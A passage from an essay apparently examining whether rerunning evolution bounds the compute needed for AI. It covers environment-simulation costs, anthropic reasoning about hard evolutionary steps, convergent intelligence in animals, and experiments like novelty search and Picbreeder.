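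If k worms share one simulated world, however, the compute needed for the world falls to w/k per worm. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so 10^21 nematodes average two million per square metre. When fifty million worms share one Minecraft-grade computer, simulating their world takes as much compute as simulating the worms. At the average density, that many worms occupy 25 square metres. Running one such computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface would therefore only double the evolution anchor.

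A commenter who replied to Sempere made a similar calculation, starting from the compute available for the environment. The worms' neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, so the environment could use another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s and the total would still round to 10^41 FLOP. Divided over the Earth's surface, that is roughly 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, about the speed of a good graphics card. The commenter thought this was probably enough for a very detailed physics simulation. The program could also simulate a smaller planet and use less compute on areas where no animals live.

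Whether it is enough depends on what a worm has to experience. Each square would contain 200 million worms, which leaves about 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. If the program updates the world ten times a second, it has 400 operations per worm per update. That could be enough to look up the food and warmth nearby and check whether the worm has bumped into something, but not to simulate grains of soil that shift as the worm pushes through them. If such details affected which nervous systems did better, 400 operations are too few.

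The same commenter doubted that worms matter much and would rather give a graphics card to each of ten billion human-sized creatures. That much compute is certainly feasible. Ten billion Minecraft-grade computers take 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a two-thousandth of what the worms' neurons take. But the first animals with neurons were small, and whatever made later brains possible happened to them. A simulation that starts with human-sized creatures skips that early history, so an engineer would have to know how to design the starting brain instead of letting evolution produce it.

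A simulation would also need to compute other organisms. Animals evolved among parasites, prey and rivals that were also evolving, so an unchanging landscape isn't an adequate substitute. Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating only what human ancestors could perceive, but saw that this would leave out organisms such as microbes, which were invisible to them but still influenced human evolution. One operation per second for each of the world's roughly 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells would add 5 × 10^46 FLOP, half a million times the evolution anchor. A program could treat them in bulk, as a rate of disease or decay, but the bacteria could then evolve only in ways the programmer had thought of.

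| What the simulation includes | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Compared with 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-grade computer | 5 × 10^27 | Negligible |
| One atmosphere, as published | 4 × 10^29 | Negligible |
| A world on 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, shared by all animals | 4 × 10^40 | 40% |
| One operation per second for every microbe | 5 × 10^46 | 500,000 times |
| A Minecraft-grade computer for every nematode | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million times |
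| One operation per second for every atom | 10^60 | 10^19 times |

Sempere passes on a rule of thumb from Misha Yagudin for judging such errors. An extra 10% is within the precision of the model, a doubling is a concern, a factor of ten is a mistake and a factor of 10^10 is a disaster. By that standard, a shared world is a concern at worst, while a private world for each worm is nearly a disaster. The difference is less dramatic when measured in years. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, reaching 5 × 10^48 FLOP would take 31 years instead of 20.

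Sharing a world also adds overhead that a count of operations leaves out. Animals and objects cross from one square to the next, so the computers simulating neighbouring squares have to keep exchanging information. If the program stops simulating empty areas, it needs memory to keep them consistent for the next visitor. Creatures that affect each other can't be simulated independently, so adding computers speeds up the simulation less than it would speed up separate trials.

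### Using the real world, or a simpler one

An experimenter could avoid the computation needed to simulate the world by putting evolving programs into robots. Shulman and Bostrom consider this and reject it, partly because nobody knows how to make robots that can survive and reproduce in the wild. Speed is an even more basic obstacle, because nobody can make the physical world run faster. Robots large enough to see would have to live in real time, and they might take millions of years to repeat important steps in evolution.

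Their main reply is that the best world for evolving intelligence is probably quite unlike the natural one. Natural environments reward fast instincts, sharp eyesight and resistance to disease. An engineer could instead build an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, and leave out everything else. Theorem-proving programs already work in a world of symbols, which takes almost no computation to run. A well-designed test might also measure a creature's competence with far fewer operations than its brain would perform over a natural lifetime, in which case the brain calculation is too high as well.

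This seems right as engineering advice, but it has a weakness as a defence of the evolution anchor, which readers raised in the discussion of Sempere's post. One reader suggested that matching evolution's computation might mean having an AI play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, with no elaborate physics. Another answered that the anchor is supposed to be a generous upper limit based on something evolution did at least once, so it should keep the complications of the real process even if engineers could probably do without them. The second reader has the stronger argument here. Evolution produced human intelligence in the physical world, and nobody has seen it do so in a world of simple games. Replacing the physical world with games therefore reduces the computation needed but gives up the evidence that the search works.

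It is also hard to say how much less compute would be needed. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about five hours trying to extrapolate from the compute used by current simulations to the history of the Earth. They got stuck on how compute grows with the number of interactions, which is vastly larger in the history of life than in any existing simulation. Sempere suggests making one's expectations about the arrival of AI only about 0.1% to 10% more spread out towards later dates, and more only for people who rely heavily on the evolution anchor.

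### What AI systems have managed to learn without a rich world

Go is good evidence that an agent can learn a great deal in an extremely simple world. The board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, and a computer can update it with a handful of operations. AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert players and then improved by playing against itself. A later version learned only from self-play. The difficulty in these games came from the opponent, which got better whenever the player did, and a copy of the player takes no more compute to run than the player itself. Cotra made the same point about richer worlds. If a simulation needs several intelligent creatures, they can all be copies of one model, so the compute goes to running their brains and the environment needs little.

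This weakens the case for simulating nature in detail, but only for abilities that a game exercises. A program that has mastered Go has never had to find out what the rules are, recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle or decide which of several problems deserves its attention. Animals constantly needed these abilities in their natural environments, but no amount of Go can require them.

Developers can also train a neural network, called a learned world model, on recordings of an environment until it can predict what happens next. Another program, the learner, can then practise inside these predictions. This saves the programmer from writing rules for water, cloth or soil. It doesn't necessarily save computation, because the network has to run whenever the learner acts, and a network that produces detailed images can easily need more operations than a nematode's entire nervous system.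 The predictions are also reliable only in situations that resemble the recordings. A learner that searches hard for high scores may find and exploit errors in the predictions, which would not help it in the real world.

Text most reduces the computation needed to supply an environment. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one word takes roughly 6 × 10^11 operations, about as many as a Minecraft-grade computer performs in a second, while fetching the word takes almost none, so the ratio w/b above is practically zero. Yet the text still carries information about the physical world. The sentence "the finches' beaks grew deeper after the drought" exists because a drought killed birds and biologists spent years measuring the survivors. Whoever trains a model on that sentence gets their result without having to simulate the island, the birds or the biologists.

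A model that learns only from a fixed collection of writing can't try an action and see what happens. An animal can bite a seed to find out whether it is edible, but the model depends on somebody having bitten the seed and written about it. For common questions, somebody usually has. To cover everything a curious learner might try, though, the collection would need an entry for every possible action and its result, and at some point simulating the seed would take fewer resources than compiling those entries.

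## Does the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth show that it is easy to evolve?

The compute estimates so far cover one history of life on one planet. If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, a single simulated run would probably fail too, and an engineer would need to run many. Shulman and Bostrom contrast *Non-hard Intelligence*, where evolution produces intelligence on most planets with life, with *Hard Intelligence*, where it does so on only one in 10^1000.

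The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it is easy to evolve, because every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it failed everywhere else. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. A simulated Earth is not guaranteed to succeed in this way, because its programmers exist whether or not intelligence evolves inside it.

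Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so the presence of sonar on Earth is evidence that sonar isn't terribly hard to evolve. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilisations or on all of them. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. The same calculation seems to give no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because a civilisation is certain to find intelligence on its own planet under either hypothesis.

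### God's coin toss

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence can be evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with an example. God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. One of them discovers that she is in room 7. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

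The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) holds that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which is the group they count themselves among. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 1% of people are. So for someone in one of those rooms,

P(heads) = 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

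or about 99%. Before she saw her room number, the answer was 50%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, people should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so before she sees her room number she should consider tails a hundred times as likely. Seeing that she is in room 7 then exactly cancels this factor, leaving her with a 50% probability for tails.

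Under the SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the existence of humans doesn't distinguish Non-hard from Hard Intelligence, because all members of the class come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under the SIA, the existence of humans favors Non-hard Intelligence almost conclusively. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so its odds relative to Hard Intelligence rise by a factor of 10^1000. Even if biologists found evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence before this update, the odds after it would be 10^976 to one against Hard Intelligence.

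Two observations slightly weaken the SIA's support for the view that intelligence evolves easily. Humans appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and few civilisations would arise so late if intelligence evolved quickly and reliably. We also see no aliens. These facts might favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and fails to evolve on some planets, but that would still be easy enough for the evolutionary argument.

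Shulman describes the SIA's conclusion as "almost an a priori argument", and critics object to it for that reason. Under the SIA, anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it without any astronomical evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that the SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes".

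This seems a good reason not to base a forecast on the SIA, but the SSA has a problem too, because its answer depends on the reference class and it has no rule for choosing one. If the woman in room 7 limits her reference class to people in the first ten rooms, learning her room number doesn't move her from 50%. Still, the SSA at least allows evidence from the Earth's history to matter.

### Five locks in one hour

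In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution as evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans appeared on a timescale similar to the lifetime of the Sun, which is a strange coincidence, because the speed of evolution has no obvious connection with how fast a star burns. Intelligence would therefore be expected to typically take either far less time than a star lasts or far more. If it took far less, humans should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far more, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the rare planets where it does evolve, it must do so before the star makes them uninhabitable, which explains the coincidence.

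Carter attributed the difficulty to a few hard steps, meaning evolutionary changes that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated such steps with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Somebody has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost everyone fails. In one successful attempt, the times are roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The times for the two easy locks are clearly shorter, but the other three are similar, even though one of those locks is a hundred times harder than another. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the attempts that succeed.

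The reason is a short piece of algebra. Suppose a step happens at a constant rate λ. If it is hard, the chance that it has happened by time t is small, and roughly λt. For two steps the chance is λ₁λ₂t²/2, where the half is there because they must happen in the right order. For n steps it is

λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The chance of success therefore grows as time to the power n. Among planets that succeed before they become uninhabitable at time T, the share that had succeeded by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ, because the λs cancel. The timing can therefore help us estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

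Hanson assumed that the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left. If its whole habitable period is about 5.5 billion years, humans arrived 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, the formula gives 0.8⁷ = 0.21, which matches Hanson's result that 21% of successful planets would have succeeded this early.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
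| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

On average, successful planets have T/(n + 1) of time left. The Earth has about a fifth of its time left, which fits four steps best, though one planet is too little evidence to rule out one step or ten. Carter originally proposed one or two because he thought the biosphere would last until the Sun left its main phase, about five billion years from now. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

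Shulman and Bostrom find the table somewhat reassuring because it excludes histories with hundreds of lucky breakthroughs. But the reassurance is limited, because even a single step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would be consistent with the Earth's timing.

The timing of evolution on Earth also can't show whether most kinds of nervous system are dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the first nervous system to evolve on a planet fills the available niches and keeps out any better design. If nervous systems evolve easily but most of them can never develop into a human brain, most planets will never produce human-level intelligence. On the few that happened to start with the right kind, intelligence would evolve on the same timetable as if no luck had been involved.

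### The last six million years

For AI, which evolutionary steps were hard matters more than how many were. A simulation that starts with neurons would need much more compute if the design of brains was unlikely to evolve, but no more if the origin of life was unlikely.

Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. A rough calculation supports this. If there were seven hard steps and the last had just finished, the other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. Each would have a 0.14% chance of falling in the last six million years, so the chance that at least one did would be about 0.8%.

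This leaves room for exactly one such step, and becoming human might have been it. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes how such a step could fit into otherwise gradual evolution. Natural selection steadily improves an "easy" part of the brain, which works together with a crude rule of thumb. Then, by sheer luck, a far better mechanism replaces the rule of thumb, and selection goes back to improving the rest. An engineer following the same path would make steady progress up to roughly the level of a chimpanzee and then get stuck.

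### Were the steps hard at all?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how hard particular evolutionary steps were, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. They chose four steps: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotic cells (the complex cells that make up animals and plants), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assumed very little about difficulty at the start, allowing the expected waiting time for each step to be anything from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years, with every factor of ten equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved.

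In the version with life, eukaryotic cells and intelligence, the starting probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of reaching intelligence was 27%. Accounting for the dates when these appeared on Earth reduced it to 0.2%. About 94% of the final probability was on waiting times so long that the chance of reaching intelligence is below one in 10^12.

The dates have this effect because they rule out short waiting times but not long ones. If a step took a billion years on Earth, its typical waiting time is very unlikely to be a million years, but it could easily be a billion billion, since the planets lucky enough to complete the step would look the same either way. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the longest waiting time considered at the start, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit is arbitrary. With a limit of about 40 billion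 years per step, the same model gives a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving is above one in ten.

They consider such a low limit unrealistic, partly because combinations multiply quickly. If a step needs N particular yes-or-no features all at once, its rate falls as 2^−N, so needing a hundred features makes it about 10^30 times slower. This argument is sound if the features are useless separately. If each one helps a little, natural selection can accumulate them one at a time, which takes far less time. Biologists do not know which of these cases describes the origin of life or of language.

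In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues reject an earlier part of the argument, Carter's statement that he could think of no particular reason why an easy process should have been so delayed. They reply that the history of the ancient Earth provides several reasons, and their main example is the lack of oxygen. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago and did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. An open fire needs about 88%. Humans may have evolved late simply because the Earth could not support them earlier.

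Mills and colleagues also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Or the first lineage to succeed may have filled the niche, or changed the planet so much that nothing could repeat the step. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for instance, acquired a photosynthetic organelle directly from free-living bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. Until biologists recognised this, they had long believed that complex cells had done so only once, more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

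Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated the objection about oxygen. In one test, they allowed land vertebrates to evolve only after oxygen rose, about 800 million years ago, and intelligence only after land vertebrates appeared. They still found a probability of more than 60% that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in 10^12. But their starting assumptions for a two-step model already gave this a probability of 34% before they considered the evolutionary dates, so much of the pessimism came from those assumptions.

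Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was likely, and they say that nobody knows whether it was. If oxygen rarely builds up on planets with life, Earth was lucky in its geology rather than in its evolution. That would matter a great deal to anyone looking for aliens, but hardly at all to a programmer simulating evolution, who can set the oxygen level.

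Telescope observations may eventually settle part of the dispute. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find planets with atmospheres like those of every stage of the Earth's past. But an oxygen-rich atmosphere wouldn't show whether anything there has a brain, and only the steps involving brains matter for AI.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages, is better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than human intelligence is. People could not exist without intelligent ancestors, so human intelligence is subject to a selection effect. That effect doesn't explain intelligence in animals outside the human line, such as octopuses, because people could have existed without it.

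The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny, wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless use tools, remember and communicate visually, and have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from the human line about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors, and one review ranks them with the non-human great apes.

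If evolving a crow's abilities from their wormlike common ancestor had taken one-in-a-million luck, we would not expect octopuses and elephants to have evolved similar abilities independently. This repeated evolution is stronger evidence than the timing because it limits how hard the steps were as well as how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise find that when a step has occurred twice independently, we can rule out extremely long waiting times that dates alone cannot exclude.

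However, the separate lineages may all have benefited from the same luck. They inherited neurons from their common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth. Some obscure feature of those first neurons could have been very improbable and essential to every clever animal since. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had.

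Crows and elephants may also have shared a lucky environment. Birds and mammals both diversified after an asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If that impact made room for cleverer animals on land, the two cases are less independent than they appear.

It is also uncertain whether these brains could develop much further. A chess program beats any human at chess, but its methods are of little use for anything else. An octopus's brain might likewise use methods that work well for an octopus but could never be extended to human thought. Mills and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that nearly every ability behind human technology exists to some degree in other species, so the difference is one of degree. That is good evidence about the individual abilities, but a large difference in degree can still be hard to produce.

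No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the last stretch of its evolution is hard. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user, and they may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will have no equals even where the last stretch is easy.

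This leaves two main steps that could have required enormous luck, the evolution of the first neurons and the evolution of humans from clever animals. Engineers can partly avoid the first step because they have working neurons to study and models that predict neurons' behaviour well, though the models may lack something that matters. They have no such help with the second step unless they copy the human brain.

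### How much luck would add to the cost

Ege Erdil, who made the earlier estimate based on sunlight, also tried to estimate how much computation this luck adds to the evolution anchor. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he treats evolution as a search running on many planets, only a few of which produce general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he concluded the anchor should be raised by between zero and six orders of magnitude, to between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

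Erdil relied on a model by Hanson in which a civilisation that expands through space arises about once in every 10^20 planets. Simulating that many Earths would take 10^61 FLOP, so six orders of magnitude may seem too few. But Erdil also used a point made by John Schulman, an AI researcher (not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom). Schulman wrote that running N separate computations and keeping the best one is "way less useful than doing an N times longer serial computation".

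Someone trying to open a series of locks may need an astronomical number of attempts if all the locks close again after each hour. If they can keep going, they need far less time in total, because the opened locks stay open. A simulation can keep going in this way because its sun need never burn out.

The formula for hard steps gives an idea of the saving. Suppose that one Earth-length run succeeds with a chance of 10^−20 and that all the hard steps are equally hard. Setting (λT)ⁿ/n! equal to 10^−20 gives the rate λ, and the expected length of a single uninterrupted run is then n/λ:

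| Hard steps | Length of one run, in Earth histories | Extra orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 million | 6.9 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 100 | 2.0 |

Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve, so these figures are close to Erdil's. They may be too high for a search that starts with neurons, because the 10^20 planets include those that failed at an earlier stage, such as the origin of life.

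The saving disappears if nearly all the improbability is in a single step (top row), because a long run then has no earlier successes to preserve. The timing of human evolution can't rule this out, so six orders of magnitude is a reasonable estimate within Hanson's model, but the Earth could have been luckier than that.

Simulating many generations would also take a long time, even on unlimited hardware, because the generations must run in sequence. A programmer could avoid some of the delay by running many worlds at once and, whenever one of them passed a hard step, copying it over all the others. But she would have to recognise the step when it happened, which might be hard because a primitive nervous system that could eventually evolve into a human brain might look exactly like one that never could.

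Erdil's lower figure of zero comes from a different argument. He suggests that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years. If hard steps are evenly spaced, the most recent one should have happened about 300 million years ago, so he concludes that none of those abilities needed special luck. This conclusion seems too quick, because even spacing makes it unlikely that two hard steps fell within the last ten million years, but if becoming human was the last hard step, it would have happened in that period.

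## How much of natural selection's effort went into intelligence?

A rerun of evolution could need more compute than the evolution anchor because of luck, but it could need much less if it selected specifically for intelligence. Natural selection was never a search for intelligence, and a better brain often didn't help an animal leave more offspring.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons why natural selection may not favor intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, and clever animals may take longer to mature, which delays their first offspring. Learning also helps only animals that live long enough to use it. If a mouse needs three months to learn where the owls hunt, and owls eat most mice within two months, genes for that kind of learning will hardly spread. This also delays later improvements that build on those genes.

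Natural selection also acted on many traits unrelated to intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for instance, evolved against each other in a Red Queen race, where both sides keep changing and neither gains a lasting lead. A mutation that helps a worm survive an infection can spread even if it doesn't improve the worm's brain.

An engineer simulating evolution can leave out parasites, storms and most other causes of early death. She can also leave out molecular evolution, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest may have accounted for a large part of all selection on Earth. The evolution anchor already excludes molecular evolution, so subtracting it again would count the same saving twice.

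The demands of a large brain and a long childhood are harder to avoid, because simulating them takes extra operations, just as sustaining them in nature takes extra food. But an engineer can keep a candidate that needs a lot of computation because it looks promising, whereas an animal that needed a lot of food had to out-reproduce less demanding animals straight away.

### What the first neurons inherited

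Eric Baum, the AI researcher whose dissenting view of the genome Shulman and Bostrom cite, estimates very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. That is far too few for evolution to have found its designs by brute force. DNA has four letters, so even 10^40 creatures could not have tried every sequence of 67 letters, and genomes are vastly longer than that.

Part of the explanation is that selection keeps partial successes. Baum adds that the genome's organisation represents designs well, so changes to it are more likely to produce something useful. Palermo (2020), reviewing Baum's book, describes the genome as a compact program that compresses the results of evolution's computation, and attributes the generality of the human mind to that compactness.

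If Baum is right, the first animals with neurons already had a very good system for producing new designs, and the evolution anchor leaves out the earlier evolution that produced that system. Engineers can read DNA, but they don't know how to use its organisation as a language for writing minds, so they would need a substitute. A poor one could offset some of the compute saved by ignoring parasites.

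### Five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies would plausibly reduce the compute needed by many orders of magnitude, but for all they knew it could be 5, 10 or 25. The table applies each figure to the evolution anchor. The last column uses Cotra's assumption that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over thirty years.

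| Saving | FLOP left | Compared with training Grok 4 | Years at fivefold growth | Thirty-year human lives it could simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 times | 20 | 10^17 |
| 5 orders | 10^36 | 2 billion times | 13 | 10^12 |
| 10 orders | 10^31 | 20,000 times | 6 | 10 million |
| 25 orders | 10^16 | A fifty-billionth | 0 | Ten seconds of one life |

A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is not credible, because ten seconds is too short to test even one human-sized brain, let alone evolve one. The saving is more plausible at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^51 FLOP, where it would leave slightly less computation than Grok 4's training took. But that estimate assumes extremely detailed neurons, at 10^10 FLOP/s each, so the remaining computation would run one human brain of 10^11 neurons for about three and a half days. To save 25 orders of magnitude, an engineer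 would need a design that takes far less computation than a brain, which is different from aiming selection better.

In *Superintelligence reading group 3*, a discussion hosted by Grace, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the computation needed to repeat evolution with what people might pay for it. He valued a program that could do this at about $500 billion, enough at the time to buy about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. That was still 10 to 20 orders of magnitude too little computation. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would not have closed the gap, and a saving of 10 would have closed it only on the most favourable estimate.

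Ignoring other traits is unlikely to speed up a search for intelligence by even five orders of magnitude. Suppose a breeder scores animals on the sum of n traits that are independent, equally variable and equally heritable. Each trait then improves at 1/√n of the rate it would if the breeder selected for it alone. Selecting for a hundred traits instead of one therefore slows progress on intelligence by a factor of ten. Slowing it by a factor of 100,000 would take ten billion traits, about three times the number of letters in the human genome. This model leaves out periods when selection favoured smaller brains, which would have reversed progress instead of slowing it.

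A smaller population could save much more compute. Most of the 10^21 worms in the anchor had no descendants, and simulating only 10^11 of them would cut the compute by a factor of 10^10. This works only if the search doesn't need the variety the other worms provided. Experiments on much simpler problems suggest that variety can matter a great deal, and that selecting only for progress toward a goal can make the goal harder to reach.

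### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version of the experiment, a network's score depended on how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. In the other, which they called novelty search, the score ignored the goal and measured how far the robot finished from where other robots had finished. The program found the k nearest finishing points, among the current population and an archive of past robots, and averaged the distances to them:

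novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Both versions used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley also tried giving the networks random scores. They ran each method 40 times per maze, testing up to 250,000 robots in each run.

| What the score rewarded | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the harder maze |
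|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 | 39 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 | 4 |

The harder maze has dead ends close to the goal, while the correct route first leads away from it. When robots are scored on closeness to the goal, one stuck in a dead end therefore scores better than one that has started along the correct route, and selection removes the second robot. Novelty search keeps the second robot because few others have reached the same place. Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as selection for closeness to the goal.

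The difference was smaller with a simulated two-legged robot. After 50 runs of each method, the robots that novelty search produced walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those selected for distance. Early robots all fall over, so selecting for distance rewards the ones that fall furthest forward. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls at once gets a poor score, although walking needs that rhythm.

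An obvious objection is that the score in the maze was bad. Anyone with a map could have measured distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, and selecting for the goal would then have worked. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar, which is to give evolving programs a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. Lehman and Stanley reply that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to know the intermediate steps in advance. This seems right for early brains at least, since nobody knows which features of a worm's nervous system made later brains possible.

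Novelty search doesn't solve the problem either. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for selection by closeness to the goal, because robots could earn high scores by wandering into empty space. Its original success depended on the walls and on the researchers' decision to measure novelty only by where a robot finished. An evolving mind has far more ways to do something new but useless.

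Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project, found that selecting for the goal beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment.

### Breeding a skull

Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures, is a stranger example. Each picture comes from a small network that calculates the brightness of every point from the point's position. The site shows a user 15 pictures, the user picks the most appealing ones, and the program mutates the networks behind them to make the next 15. Other users can continue from any published picture. One series passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and reached a skull after 74 generations, although the people choosing the earlier pictures weren't looking for one.

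Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used Picbreeder's algorithm to try to evolve six of its pictures again, this time selecting for resemblance to the finished picture. They did 20 runs per picture, each with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
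|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

A full run tested 4.5 million pictures, whereas the original skull took about 1,100. The early ancestors of the skull and the eye looked nothing like a skull or an eye, so selecting for resemblance would have eliminated them. Even successful runs for the two simplest pictures produced networks two to four times as large as the originals, because each small gain in resemblance added another patch to the network.

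The comparison is somewhat unfair to goal-directed search, because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures people had already found. Picbreeder can be good at producing interesting pictures even if any particular picture is extremely hard to find twice. Woolley and Stanley say that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. An engineer trying to build intelligence doesn't have to reproduce the human brain and could accept any of a great many designs. Picbreeder's users also guided the search with their own sight and taste, which an automatic search for intelligence would lack.

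Still, the experiment is good evidence that resemblance to the finished product can be a terrible guide to the early steps. Scoring worm-like creatures on human reasoning tests would probably make the same mistake. The highest scorers would be those with some trick that gains a point or two, not necessarily those whose descendants could learn to reason.

### Niches, half-built wings and rivals

Natural selection had no target design to compare organisms with. Lehman and Stanley suggest viewing it partly as a passive novelty search in which a creature only has to survive and reproduce, though they say there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty. An animal that finds a new way to live escapes some of its competitors, so very different designs can coexist for millions of years. A program that keeps only the most intelligent candidates has no equivalent of these niches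 unless someone builds one in.

Traits in nature could also be useful before they had their present function. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any animal flew with them. A program that rewarded only flight would not have favored the first feathers. Some parts of the brain may have a similar history. If so, an engineer who rewards only reasoning would discard their early versions, which were useful for something else.

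In evolution, rivals kept making the problem harder, much as self-play did for AlphaGo, so nobody had to design the next test. Programmers have copied this by letting evolving programs compete, with some impressive successes. But Lehman and Stanley report that these contests often stall at mediocre performance, cycle through the same strategies, or let one side get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from losing. An engineer can therefore leave out the race against parasites fairly safely, but leaving out predators and competitors might remove much of what made intelligence useful.

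### Why mutations favour simple shapes

Mutations change genes, but selection acts mostly on the bodies that develop from them, and development produces some forms far more often than others. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) explain this with monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey has a 1/M^1000 chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits, but a 1/M^21 chance of typing a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times. Random changes to instructions therefore favour results that short instructions can produce, such as symmetrical or repeated structures.

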